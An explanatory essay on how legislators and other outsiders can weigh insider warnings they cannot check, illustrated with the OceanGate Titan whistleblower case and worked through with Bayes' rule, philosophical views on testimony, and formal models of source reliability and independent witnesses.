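# How outsiders should weigh insider warnings they cannot check

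## Why insider claims are hard to weigh

People who work in an organisation are often the first to learn that it is doing something dangerous or dishonest. Some of them tell legislators, regulators or journalists, who frequently have to act before they can see the evidence. Lawyers and philosophers have long studied how much to believe in that position, and statisticians and economists have worked on the problem too. Here, an insider is someone whose work gives them knowledge of an organisation that the public and its regulators lack. An outsider is anyone who must judge the insider's claim without that knowledge.

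Suppose an engineer tells a legislator that her employer is selling an unsafe product, and the company denies it. The test records that might settle the question are trade secrets, and the engineer has signed an agreement not to share them. The legislator has a few weeks to decide whether to call a hearing. In the US House of Representatives, the legislator's staff may also have to turn documents away at first. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Case Management Intake Workflow* (2021), a guide for House offices, advises them to take none until they feel sure they can do so safely.

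The preamble of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of EU law, gives a good reason to listen to insiders anyway. The firms that make and distribute a product hold most of the evidence about its safety, so their staff are much closer to that evidence than any authority is.

### What the insider is claiming

"The product is unsafe" can mean several things, and an outsider's chance of checking the claim depends on which one is meant. The case of David Lochridge shows the differences. He was director of marine operations at OceanGate, an American company that built a carbon-fibre submersible, the Titan, to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. In January 2018 he wrote a critical inspection report, and the company fired him within days. In June 2023 the Titan imploded on a dive, killing all five people aboard.

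Lochridge reported some defects that he could see directly. His *Quality Inspection Report* (2018) lists visible voids and delaminations (places where the layers had come apart) in pieces cut from the ends of the hull, and glue coming away from the seams of a ballast bag. Anyone with access to the workshop could have confirmed these the same day. That includes a regulator with powers of entry, but not a journalist. Even Lochridge could not inspect the outside of the hull, because the engineering department had already ordered it to be coated. He therefore judged the hull partly from its offcuts, and asked for a non-destructive inspection (a scan that leaves the material intact) before anyone dived in it.

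A technical judgement goes beyond what anyone has observed. OceanGate planned to rely on acoustic monitoring, which detects the sounds of a hull starting to break. Lochridge argued in a court filing that such a system would give its alarm "often milliseconds before an implosion", according to CBS News' *Titan submersible maker OceanGate faced safety lawsuit in 2018*. Checking that claim takes another expert, the design data, the company's cooperation and probably a programme of tests, which together take months. Competent engineers may also disagree in good faith. The public got an authoritative answer only in 2026, in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. Its investigators found that no test had shown the system would consistently warn in time, and that it did not function as intended on the last dive. Those findings support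 the advice against relying on the system, but they don't confirm the figure of milliseconds.

Lochridge also made a forecast. In legal documents quoted by Fortune (2023), he said that diving without such an inspection would expose passengers to "potential extreme danger". Outsiders could test that claim only by waiting to see what happened, which is a poor test. By the Canadian board's count, the Titan reached the seabed near the Titanic 14 times in 2021 and 2022, and an outside observer could have concluded that Lochridge had been wrong. The hull that eventually failed was also a second one, built after OceanGate found the first carbon-fibre cylinder damaged in 2019, and Lochridge had never inspected it. His warning about testing and monitoring still applied to the new hull, but his observations of the old one did not.

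The hardest claims to check are about what managers knew and whether they put money first. At a Coast Guard hearing in 2024, Lochridge attributed the cost-cutting to a desire to start making a profit, but he also admitted that he did not know about the company's finances, according to ABC7 Chicago's *OceanGate whistleblower says he had 'no confidence' in development of Titan sub*. Good Morning America reported that he answered "Arrogance" when asked why the company had moved its engineering in-house. Testing such claims requires internal emails, minutes and sworn evidence, which usually become available only through a court or an official inquiry, years later. Even then, "knew" can be ambiguous. OceanGate's managers knew that they had not done the inspection Lochridge wanted, but they are much less likely to have known that the hull would fail, since the chief executive was piloting the submersible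 when it did.

A single complaint often contains all of these, and an insider who is right about a skipped test may be guessing about what happened in the boardroom. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Intake Checklist* tells House staff to ask how the whistleblower obtained the information, and to ask about supporting documents, colleagues who could corroborate the account, and any investigation already under way elsewhere. The answers help to separate what the engineer saw from what she worked out or heard from others.

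The timing of an insider's statement also matters. In 2018 Lochridge wrote that the hull needed inspection to verify its integrity. In 2024 he testified, "I knew that hull would fail." The later statement is more striking, but he made it after the hull had failed, and an outsider in 2018 had only the more cautious one.

Some outsiders did have the power to check. Lochridge complained in 2018 to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. OSHA says it referred his safety allegations to the Coast Guard, according to WCMY, a radio station. The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable* reports that the Coast Guard's own investigation later concluded that OSHA had failed to follow up the complaint properly. So a claim that could be checked may still go unchecked, because each official can assume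 that someone else is handling it.

### Grounds for doubt on both sides

The usual reply to an insider's warning is that he is disgruntled, since someone who has lost a job or a promotion may exaggerate or invent claims to get even. Lochridge had a grievance by the middle of 2018. OceanGate had sued him, alleging breach of contract, fraud and misappropriation of trade secrets, among other things, and he had countersued for wrongful dismissal. But he wrote the inspection report while the company still employed him, so a grievance over being fired cannot explain it. The order of events is therefore worth establishing early.

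Ideology is a different worry. An engineer who thinks no carbon-fibre hull should ever carry people will object to any such hull, whether or not it is safe. Testing her honesty does not help much, because she may be sincere. The outsider needs to know whether she would have said the same thing about a safe product.

The third ground, selection, applies even when the speaker is not at fault. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one member of a group can act alone, for instance by publishing a secret. Everyone in the model means well and makes an independent, unbiased estimate of whether acting would do good. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as the group grows. By the same formula,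 if each of a company's thousand employees has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly concluding that a safe product is dangerous and saying so, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. An outsider hears only from whoever raised the alarm, not from the rest of the company.

Selection also happens inside the organisation. Most people who report do so internally first, according to the preamble of the EU directive. If managers fix the problem, or persuade the employee that there was none, the complaint probably goes no further. The complaints that reach a legislator are therefore weighted towards those that managers rejected, ignored or never saw.

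Each of these doubts applies in some form to the company too. It has sales to protect and legal liability to limit, which can bias it as a grudge can bias an insider. Its managers may also believe in the project as strongly as any critic opposes it. In 2019 OceanGate published a blog post explaining why no outside body had certified the Titan. The post called bringing outsiders up to speed on each innovation before real-world testing "an anathema to rapid innovation". OceanGate seems to have sincerely believed this, and it was also arguing against any outside check on its work.

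Selection also affects the denial, because the staff who remain to vouch for a product may be those who never objected to it. Newswav's *Titan sub disaster caused by design flaws and company failures* quotes the Canadian investigators' finding that some OceanGate employees with specialist knowledge left or lost their jobs after raising safety concerns. Jason Melvin, one of the investigators, told CJME there had been "a little bit of group think" at the company. An outsider who had asked the remaining staff in 2022 might have found them honest and in agreement, but learned little about whether the submersible was safe.

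Lawsuits do not reliably bring out the truth either. Lochridge and OceanGate settled theirs within months on undisclosed terms, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported, and he dropped his OSHA case. People settle strong cases as well as weak ones, often because they cannot afford to keep litigating.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

All these doubts tell the outsider to discount what people say, without telling her by how much. The standard tool for that is a theorem of the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, and its most convenient version uses odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out, new evidence multiplies the odds by a single number:

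posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the outsider gave the claim before hearing the report, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of receiving this report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false. Doctors use the same quantity for a diagnostic test, where it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The outsider can treat an insider as a similar test, which sometimes gives a positive result when nothing is wrong.

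The figures in this example are invented. The legislator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the product is unsafe. A calm employee who has no quarrel with the company would report a danger with probability 0.30 if the product were unsafe and 0.03 if it were safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.03 = 10, so a report from this employee raises the odds that the product is unsafe from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%.

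If the employee is angry, she is more likely to report whether or not the product is safe. Her probability of reporting might be 0.50 if it is unsafe and 0.15 if it is safe. The ratio of the two then falls to about 3.3, the odds that the product is unsafe become 3.3 to 9, and the probability that it is unsafe is about 27%.

Out of 1,000 companies like this one, 100 sell an unsafe product. Calm employees would produce 30 true reports and 27 false ones, while angry employees would produce 50 true reports and 135 false ones. The angry employees would expose more of the real dangers, but most of their reports would be false.

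So anger weakens the report without cancelling it. The angry employee's report still raises the legislator's estimate that the product is unsafe from 10% to 27%, a large increase for the word of one person with a grudge. Her report would be worthless only if anger made her exactly as likely to complain about a safe product as about an unsafe one. Her motive matters only if it changes the ratio of those two likelihoods, so knowing that she is bitter isn't enough to judge her report without also knowing how often bitter people complain when nothing is wrong. Her silence would also be stronger evidence of safety than a calm colleague's, lowering the estimate from 10% to about 6% rather than 7%.

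A reporter's motives can affect how far to believe her. This doesn't conflict with the EU directive, under which motives are irrelevant to whether she deserves protection from retaliation. The directive covers reporters who had reasonable grounds to believe what they said, even if they were honestly mistaken.

We can use the same rule to measure the selection problem. In the company of a thousand, each employee has a 0.001 chance of complaining if the product is safe. If we assume that the chance is 0.01 when the product is unsafe, the ratio for one employee picked in advance is 10 again. But if the legislator learns only that at least one of the thousand has complained, the chance of that is nearly 100% if the product is unsafe and 63% if it is safe. That ratio is about 1.6, which raises a 10% suspicion only to 15%. The speaker's position therefore matters a great deal. If only five people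 are in a position to know about the hull and one of them complains, there were few people who could have raised a false alarm. Lochridge, whose job included inspecting the hull, was much closer to the employee picked in advance than to the one crank in a thousand.

The same calculation applies to a denial. Innocent and guilty companies both nearly always deny accusations. If an innocent company has a 95% chance of denying one and a guilty company has a 90% chance, the denial lowers the legislator's estimate that the company is guilty from 53% to 51%. A denial that comes with the test records is stronger evidence, because a guilty company would find that hard to produce.

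The 14 successful dives to the Titanic were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. A submersible with a 1 in 20 chance of killing everyone aboard on each dive would still survive 14 dives about 49% of the time. That is about half as likely as for a craft that is sure to survive, so the successes would only lower a 53% suspicion of such a danger to 35%. The Canadian board concluded that damage had probably built up in the hull with each dive, in which case the early successes were even weaker evidence.

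Two people can agree on the likelihood ratio and still reach very different conclusions. After hearing the calm employee's report, a legislator who began at 1% should end at about 9%, and one who began at 50% should end at about 91%. Their disagreement comes from what they believed before they heard it.

Nobody has measured the 0.30 and the 0.03 for a real engineer at a real company. Rough limits can still be useful, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out for likelihood ratios in general. If the angry employee's ratio is between 2 and 5, the legislator who started at 10% should move to between 18% and 36%. The calculation gets harder when the speaker's reliability is unknown, or when several people report. It also assumes that the legislator needs some evidence about a speaker before believing her, which philosophers dispute, as the Internet Encyclopedia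 of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes.

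## What philosophers say about believing what one is told

Most of what anyone knows comes from other people. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, points out that many of us have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood. We believe in both because somebody told us. Philosophers call what other people tell us testimony, whether or not they say it in court. They disagree about whether a hearer needs evidence that the speaker is reliable before accepting testimony.

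### Evidence about the speaker

Reductionists think the hearer needs evidence. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic version of their view in *Of Miracles* (1748). He argued that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts, so our trust should vary with our experience of each kind of report. He thought we should be suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have a stake in what they say, or speak too hesitantly or too forcefully.

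Reasoning from experience can still lead to a false conclusion. Hume describes an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first accounts of it. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, although the accounts were true. An outsider who has never seen a company hide a defect could reject a true report in the same way. Hume demanded extraordinary testimony for a miracle, but products fail often enough that ordinary testimony can make a failure believable.

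Thomas Reid took the opposite view in 1764, in a text reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He held that people have an instinct to tell the truth and a matching instinct to believe what they hear. He argued that if trust came from experience, it would grow as people got older, whereas children are the most trusting and experience makes them less so.

Coady and other anti-reductionists defend a modern version of this, in which a hearer may believe a speaker unless she has a special reason to doubt him. They argue that nobody has personally checked enough reports to show that testimony is generally reliable, so a strict reductionist would have to give up most of what he knows. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is not sure the evidence is so thin. A small child can usually see the cat her mother is talking about, and can see that her mother sees it too, so she learns early that people tend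 to talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman doesn't press the point, and it doesn't help much with a hull the hearer will never see.

Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, accepts that nobody can verify testimony in general but denies that anyone has to. Hearers only need grounds for thinking that a particular speaker is sincere and competent about a particular statement. They should watch the speaker throughout for signs of deceit or error, and if they notice none, they may assume the speaker is sincere. They may assume the speaker is competent only on everyday matters that people nearly always get right, such as what they had for breakfast or what is on the table in front of them. On anything harder, hearers need to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

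This fits David Lochridge's claims about the Titan, which differed in how easily an outsider could accept them. His report that glue was coming away from the seam of a bag was close to an everyday observation, so an outsider could take his word for it fairly readily. His opinion of the acoustic monitoring system required more expertise, and to rely on it an outsider would have needed to know about his training and how much of the design he had seen.

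Kourken Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010), however, argues from psychological research on lie detection that hearers who monitor speakers do no better than hearers who trust them blindly. If so, a legislator learns little from watching the engineer's face. She can still find out what the engineer's job was and which records the engineer could see, because neither depends on spotting a lie.

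Jennifer Lackey (2006), in *It takes two to tango*, thinks both camps leave something out. She imagines someone who finds what looks like a diary in English, dropped by an alien. He knows nothing about these aliens, including whether they write diaries sincerely, and Lackey thinks he isn't justified in believing what he reads. So the hearer needs some positive reason for trust, but good reasons are not enough. In another example, Max has known Ethel for ten years and has excellent grounds for trusting her, but she is secretly in the middle of a crisis when she tells him her purse has been stolen. Lackey therefore sets conditions on both people, as *Social epistemology* lists them: the hearer must believe the claim because of what the speaker said, the speaker's testimony must in fact be reliable, and the hearer must have suitable reasons for accepting it. An outsider can do her part and still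 fail to learn the truth, because the insider was unreliable in a way the outsider couldn't detect.

### When the speaker has a motive to mislead

The dispute matters most when the speaker is a stranger with nothing to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard example is asking somebody the way to a petrol station. It adds that hearers would have special reason to doubt an assertion that was blatantly controversial or self-serving. When an engineer is suing her employer, her accusation and the employer's denial are usually both controversial and self-serving.

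Once an outsider knows that a speaker has a motive to mislead, on all of these views he has to look for evidence about that speaker and that claim. For an anti-reductionist, the motive is a special reason for doubt, so the default of believing what one is told is no longer enough. Reid himself thought that nobody lies without some temptation, and that testimony is much stronger when the witnesses are disinterested and could not have colluded. Hume counted it against a witness to have an interest in what he affirms. He added that a believer may knowingly tell a falsehood "with the best intentions in the world" to promote a holy cause, so a committed insider's good character doesn't rule out a lie. Elizabeth Fricker expects even a generally trustworthy person to be less reliable about something in which she is emotionally involved, and Lackey requires positive reasons for accepting testimony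 even when no such motive is known.

None of these philosophers tells the hearer to conclude that the claim is false. Fricker says a warning sign can either cancel the hearer's right to presume that the speaker is trustworthy or be strong evidence that the speaker is untrustworthy. A grudge usually only cancels the presumption, so the sensible response is to investigate. If the engineer had fabricated an earlier complaint, that would be strong evidence that she is untrustworthy.

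Much of the philosophical argument is about when a hearer may believe something outright, but a legislator rarely has to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker principle, on which a speaker's word gives the hearer only some reason to believe. That may be enough to justify asking for the test records, even if it would not justify banning the product. Elizabeth Fricker notes that we are less ready to accept a statement unchecked when a great deal depends on it. If the product might kill people, that is a reason to check the engineer's claim quickly rather than dismiss it.

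Fricker also warns against marking a speaker down because her claim sounds unlikely. The hearer should first estimate how far to trust the speaker, and then weigh that against how improbable the claim is. In Bayesian terms, a legislator who starts at 10% has already allowed for most products being safe. If she then decides that the engineer is unreliable because his story is improbable, she counts the same doubt twice.

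### An insider against a company spokesman

When an engineer says a product is unsafe and a spokesman says it is safe, a legislator cannot believe both. Goldman points out that a right to believe people by default does not help her choose. He asks how a novice, who has no usable opinions of her own on the subject, could reasonably trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts (including their qualifications) by people who know the field, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

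A novice usually can't judge technical arguments directly, because the experts dispute the premises she would need, but she can watch how they answer each other. If the engineer has a reply to every point the company makes and the company has none to hers, Goldman thinks that is some sign that the engineer knows more. Suppose the engineer says that the hull failed a particular pressure test in March, and the company's spokesman replies that safety is its highest priority. A novice can tell, without any training in engineering, that he hasn't answered her. But a novice can easily mistake polish for knowledge, and speaking well is a spokesman's job. The engineer may also have a good reply that her confidentiality agreement forbids her to give.

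It is tempting to count how many experts are on each side. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why this can mislead. If the engineer has already made her claim, a colleague's agreement multiplies the odds by a further ratio:

P(colleague agrees, given the engineer's claim and that it is true) / P(colleague agrees, given the engineer's claim and that it is false)

A loyal friend might back the engineer 80% of the time whether or not she was right. The ratio is then 1, so the friend's support adds nothing, and the same would be true at 40% or any other rate that was equal in both cases. A colleague who did her own tests might agree 60% of the time if the engineer were right and 20% if she were wrong. The ratio is then 3, so the colleague's agreement raises the legislator's estimate from 53%, where the calm employee's report left it, to 77%. The figures for the friend, the colleague and the calm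 employee are all invented. The company's supporters need the same scrutiny. Fifty employees who all rely on one briefing from management add very little to the spokesman's denial.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. For example, a colleague might follow the engineer's lead because she has seen the engineer be right many times. Her agreement would then give the legislator some evidence about the engineer's record, even if the colleague had never looked at the hull. It seems safest to ask each supporter why she agrees.

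The engineer may be better qualified than a spokesman with a background in public relations, but the company will probably produce its own chief engineer. Outsiders can then look at the company's earlier appraisals of her. If it promoted her last year and calls her incompetent this year, the earlier opinion deserves more weight, because the company formed it before it had any reason to discredit her.

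On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Among analyses with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Money may have distorted the analysts' judgement, or companies may have chosen to sponsor work on their more promising drugs. Either way, a favourable conclusion from a company-sponsored analysis was largely predictable, and a spokesman's denial is even more so. When only one of two rival experts has a known bias, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the other. An insider and her company usually both have known biases, so the legislator has to compare those biases. A bias that everyone in a field shares is harder for the legislator to detect, because the other experts she consults will have it too.

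Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can judge some of them because certain claims become easy to check with time, even if she couldn't have assessed them when they were made. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anybody in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, a legislator can ask whether the engineer's earlier warnings inside the company came true, and whether the company kept its earlier assurances. She will usually find more evidence about the company, which makes public statements every year, than about an employee who may be speaking out for the first time. However, a record of assurances that held up can be partly luck, as OceanGate's was.

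John Hardwig, writing in 1985 and 1991, was less hopeful. As Goldman describes his view, a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly, because she lacks the expert's reasons and could not assess them if she had them. Goldman replies that she can still have her own reasons for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's, and his five kinds of evidence are meant to supply these. That seems right, but a weaker version of Hardwig's point still holds. If the company finally hands over its test records, the legislator will need somebody to interpret them. She will then be trusting the interpreter instead of the engineer, which is progress if the interpreter has no stake in the result.

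### "She is disgruntled, so ignore her"

An *ad hominem* argument attacks a speaker instead of her claim, and textbooks often treat it as a fallacy. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), thought it was sometimes reasonable. If a witness asks us to take her word for something, her credibility is part of the evidence, and so is any bias that affects it. But if she gives an argument that others can examine, her bias doesn't affect whether the premises are true or the conclusion follows. In one of Walton's examples, a parent who smokes tells a child not to. The child may fairly call the parent a hypocrite, but smoking is still bad for the child.

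The legislator should ask whether the engineer is offering evidence or only her word. If she only says that the hull failed its test, others can reply that she is bitter. That reply doesn't undermine a signed test record showing the failure, because the hull failed whatever she feels about her boss. But an angry insider might forge a document, or pick the one alarming email out of a thousand reassuring ones, so the legislator also needs to confirm that the record is genuine and ask what else is in the file. The company can usually help with both if it is willing.

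The argument also assumes that the grievance came before the warning, but Lochridge lost his job after he gave his warning. If the engineer is angry because managers ignored a real defect, her anger is partly a result of that defect, and it would be unreasonable to hold it against her claim.

The company also has motives, so a legislator who ignores everyone with a motive must ignore its spokesman too. She is then left with whatever she believed before the insider or the spokesman spoke.

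An outsider is sometimes right to set an insider's complaint aside. For example, the outsider might have only the insider's word, and know that the insider never worked near the product and has made similar accusations that turned out to be false. The insider's lack of access and her record would then be good reasons to doubt her, even if she were cheerful.

### Prejudice against the speaker

An outsider may also doubt an insider for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the hearer otherwise would. An honest mistake about a speaker's reliability does not count. She discusses a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, in which Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her fiancé. The fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion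 with a remark about female intuition, treating it as a symptom of her sex and her distress, and he loses the chance to learn what happened to his son.

Fricker is mainly concerned with prejudice against social groups, and disgruntled employees are not that kind of group. But calling an employee "disgruntled" can reflect such a prejudice, for example if colleagues call a woman emotional for a complaint they would call forceful from a man.

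Her remedy is for hearers to notice the likely effect of prejudice and raise their estimate of the speaker's credibility to what it would have been without it. This correction does not license belief without evidence. Suppose a legislator would give a male engineer's report a likelihood ratio of 10, but gives the same report from an equally well-placed woman a ratio of 2. If the legislator gave the claim a 10% probability beforehand, the woman's report raises it to 18% when it should raise it to 53%. Correcting for the prejudice closes that gap, but going above 53% would require more evidence.

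## How much a report should change one's mind

To apply Bayes' rule to an engineer's warning, a legislator would need to know how often that engineer raises true and false alarms, which she almost never knows. When a stranger tells her that a product is unsafe, she has to judge the product's safety and the stranger's reliability together, and the warning is her only new evidence about either.

### A source that may be guessing

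In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann offer a simple way to calculate how much a report should change one's mind. They assume that a source is either reliable and always tells the truth, or unreliable and answers at random, saying "unsafe" with a fixed probability *a*. The hearer can't tell which kind she is dealing with, so she assigns a probability *r* to the source being reliable.

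Real people don't answer by tossing a coin. As Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn explain in *Formal models of source reliability* (2020), the coin stands for the hearer's ignorance of how an unreliable stranger arrives at what he says. The model needs only four probabilities, which are the chances that a source will say "unsafe":

| | Product is unsafe | Product is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable source | 1 | 0 |
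| Unreliable source | a | a |

Let h be the legislator's prior probability that the product is unsafe. If it is unsafe, her chance of hearing "unsafe" is r + (1 − r)a, because a reliable source is certain to say it and an unreliable one says it with probability a. If the product is safe, only an unreliable source can say it, so the chance is (1 − r)a. Bayes' rule then gives her new belief in the claim:

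P(unsafe, given the report) = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a]

The denominator is the total chance of hearing the report, true or false. It also appears in the formula for her new trust in the source. A reliable source says "unsafe" only when the product is unsafe, and the chance of that combination is hr, so:

P(reliable, given the report) = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

Suppose that she starts with a 10% belief that the product is unsafe, gives the stranger a 50% chance of being reliable, and sets a at one half. (These figures, like those in the other examples below, are invented.) Out of 1,000 such companies, 100 sell an unsafe product. All 50 reliable sources at those companies say so, and 25 of the 50 unreliable ones say so by luck. At the 900 safe companies, none of the 450 reliable sources reports a danger, but 225 of the 450 unreliable ones do. That makes 300 reports, of which 75 are true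 and 50 come from reliable sources. Her belief that the product is unsafe therefore rises from 10% to 25%, while her trust in the stranger falls from 50% to about 17%.

A warning can reasonably make an outsider believe the claim more and trust the person who made it less. Alarms are more common where something is wrong, so a warning is some evidence for the claim. But most products are safe, so most alarms come from people who are guessing.

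She must not apply the lower figure to the same report, because that would be the double counting that Elizabeth Fricker warned against. If she cut her trust to 17% and then used that figure to reweigh the report, she would end at 13% instead of 25%.

The result also depends heavily on a, the chance that the stranger says "unsafe" when he is guessing. If a is one in ten, his report raises her probability that the hull is unsafe to 55%. If a is nine in ten, the report raises it only to 19%. An engineer who objects to every carbon-fibre hull is closer to the second case. His warning is still some evidence, because he may also have examined this hull.

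A source may also pass on a finding instead of a conclusion. A doctor can tell a patient that she has a disease, or only that her blood test came back high, and Merdes and colleagues note that the Bovens–Hartmann model needs one extra step to cover the blood test. Suppose unsafe products fail a pressure test 80% of the time and safe ones fail it 10% of the time. If the legislator trusts an engineer at 50%, his report that the product failed raises her probability that it is unsafe to 19%, compared with 25% if he simply calls it unsafe. But she would probably trust him more about a test he watched than about his overall verdict. If she trusts him at 90% about the test, his report raises the probability to 38%.

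The model assumes that a source's reliability doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Merdes and colleagues think this is reasonable for most claims, since vaccines can't affect the honesty of someone who talks about them. The assumption is less safe inside a company, because a firm that sells dangerous products may also drive out its careful engineers, leaving staff whose reports are less reliable than those from a better firm.

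### Sources who are usually wrong

In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a source is at worst useless, so a report of danger never lowers the legislator's estimate. Erik Olsson, a philosopher at Lund University, built a model that allows for systematic liars. He represents reliability as the probability x that a source's report is true, which runs from 0 for someone who always says the opposite of the truth, through 0.5 for a coin-tosser, to 1 for someone who is always right. The hearer spreads her belief over the whole range of x. If M is the average value of x, weighted by her belief, the likelihood ratio of a report is M / (1 − M).

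A legislator who leans towards trust might put the average chance that the source tells the truth at two thirds. The ratio is then 2, and a report raises her estimate that the claim is true from 10% to 18%. The report also changes the weight she gives each possible value of x, according to how probable that value made the report. Since she thought the claim unlikely, the low values gain weight, and with a typical starting spread her average trust falls from 67% to 55%. If she were certain that the source told the truth only one time in five, the ratio would be a quarter, and his report would lower her estimate to about 3%.

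People sometimes treat a claim from an unreliable source as evidence that the claim is false. In *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2015), Collins, Hahn and colleagues asked 91 people to rate from 0 to 10 how convincing various claims were, and then to rate them again after imagining that a particular person had made them. For the claim that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, some participants imagined a clinical nurse specialist and others a drug addict. Across all the claims, reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.9 points on average and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7.

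That reaction makes sense only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false. Someone who knows nothing about coughs is just as likely to recommend valium when it works as when it doesn't, so his opinion should not change the listener's mind. A resentful employee's complaint would be evidence of safety only if he complained more often about safe products than about unsafe ones. It's hard to see why he would, since a real defect gives him more to complain about. Olsson's extra range therefore seems more useful for judging people who are paid to mislead than people who are angry.

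The two models also differ over a source who contradicts himself. Suppose an engineer says the product is unsafe, then that it is safe, then that it is unsafe again. In the Bovens–Hartmann model a reliable source makes no mistakes, so the legislator must conclude that he is guessing and go back to 10%. In Olsson's model he may just be right most of the time, and his statements can still count as evidence. Olsson's model seems fairer to a witness who once misremembered a date.

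Merdes and colleagues tested both models by simulating a hearer that received ten reports from one source about one claim and revised both its belief and its trust after each report. They varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 and how often such claims were true, with 1,000 runs for each combination. They compared the two models with a hearer that knew the source's true reliability and with one whose trust in the source stayed fixed at 66%.

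When the hearers began with no idea whether the claim was likely, the two models were almost equally accurate. Surprisingly, the hearer with fixed trust did about as well as either, so revising trust according to how plausible each report sounded gained almost nothing. Neither model could detect a consistent liar, although Olsson's allows for the possibility of one. A hearer who begins by mildly trusting a liar comes to believe his lies, and each new lie then agrees with what she already believes.

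Olsson's model estimated reliability better when the hearers were told how often such claims were true, but the accuracy of their beliefs improved much less. When claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, this background knowledge influenced both models so strongly that the reports had almost no effect.

If the legislator updates after each report, the order of the reports can distort her conclusion. Suppose the stranger she trusts at 50% says "unsafe" one week and "safe" the next. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, the contradiction shows that he is guessing, so her belief that the product is unsafe should return to 10%. But if she revises her belief and her trust after the first statement, then starts from those two numbers when she hears the second, she ends at 19%. If he had said "safe" first, she would end at 15%. After hearing "unsafe", she should think that if he is reliable,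 the product is unsafe, but the two separate numbers don't record that connection. She can avoid this error by going back to her original estimates and reconsidering all his statements together, which is easier if she wrote those estimates down. But Merdes and colleagues point out that her first guess about his reliability then governs every conclusion she draws, however many reports come in.

Neither model gives a way to estimate a source's reliability when nobody has checked his earlier statements against what happened. The legislator can't work it out from the report alone, so she needs the track records that Goldman recommended, either this engineer's own or those of people like him.

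### Two witnesses and one origin

A second witness can help the legislator even when more thought about the first cannot. If another stranger, equally doubtful and unconnected to the first, also says that the product is unsafe, the likelihood ratio of 3 applies twice, and she goes from 25% to 50%. A third takes her to 75% and a fourth to 90%. Her trust in the first witness, which fell from 50% to 17% when he spoke, also rises to 33%, 50% and then 60% as the others support him.

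Ordinary people reason in roughly this way. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (2020), Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch asked 100 people about a possible British stock market crash within six months. They told participants that the historical rate was 5%, but the participants' average estimate was 32%. When an economist claimed to be completely certain of a crash, participants thought a crash more likely but trusted the economist less. After two more economists agreed, trust in the first rose again, although the first had said nothing new.

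All this depends on the witnesses being independent. If the second stranger is only repeating the first, he would say "unsafe" whether or not it was true, and the legislator should stay at 25%. The same applies if both heard the same rumour in the canteen. Before the 2003 invasion, the American case that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories rested mostly on one informant, code-named Curveball.

Often she won't know whether the second witness is repeating the first. If she thinks there is an even chance that he is, his report raises her confidence to only 32%. A serious suspicion of copying therefore removes most of the value of a second witness, and finding out where he got his information may help her more than finding a third witness.

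Even witnesses who have never spoken to each other may not be independent. Two engineers who learned the same faulty inspection method tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, either both are reliable or both are guessing, and their agreement brings the legislator's belief to 36% instead of 50%. When Madsen and colleagues told participants that all three economists had studied at the same school and followed the same theories, belief in the crash fell, and it fell furthest if the school had a bad reputation. In a second experiment, it fell even though participants didn't know whether the school was good or bad.

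Two reports must be independent given the truth, which means that if the legislator already knew whether the product was safe, one report would tell her nothing more about whether the other would come. Two honest witnesses to the same fault will usually agree, and their agreement is no sign of collusion. *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) shows that two witnesses who are independent in this sense make guilt more probable than one witness could, but that testimonies can be independent in other senses without being worth more than one.

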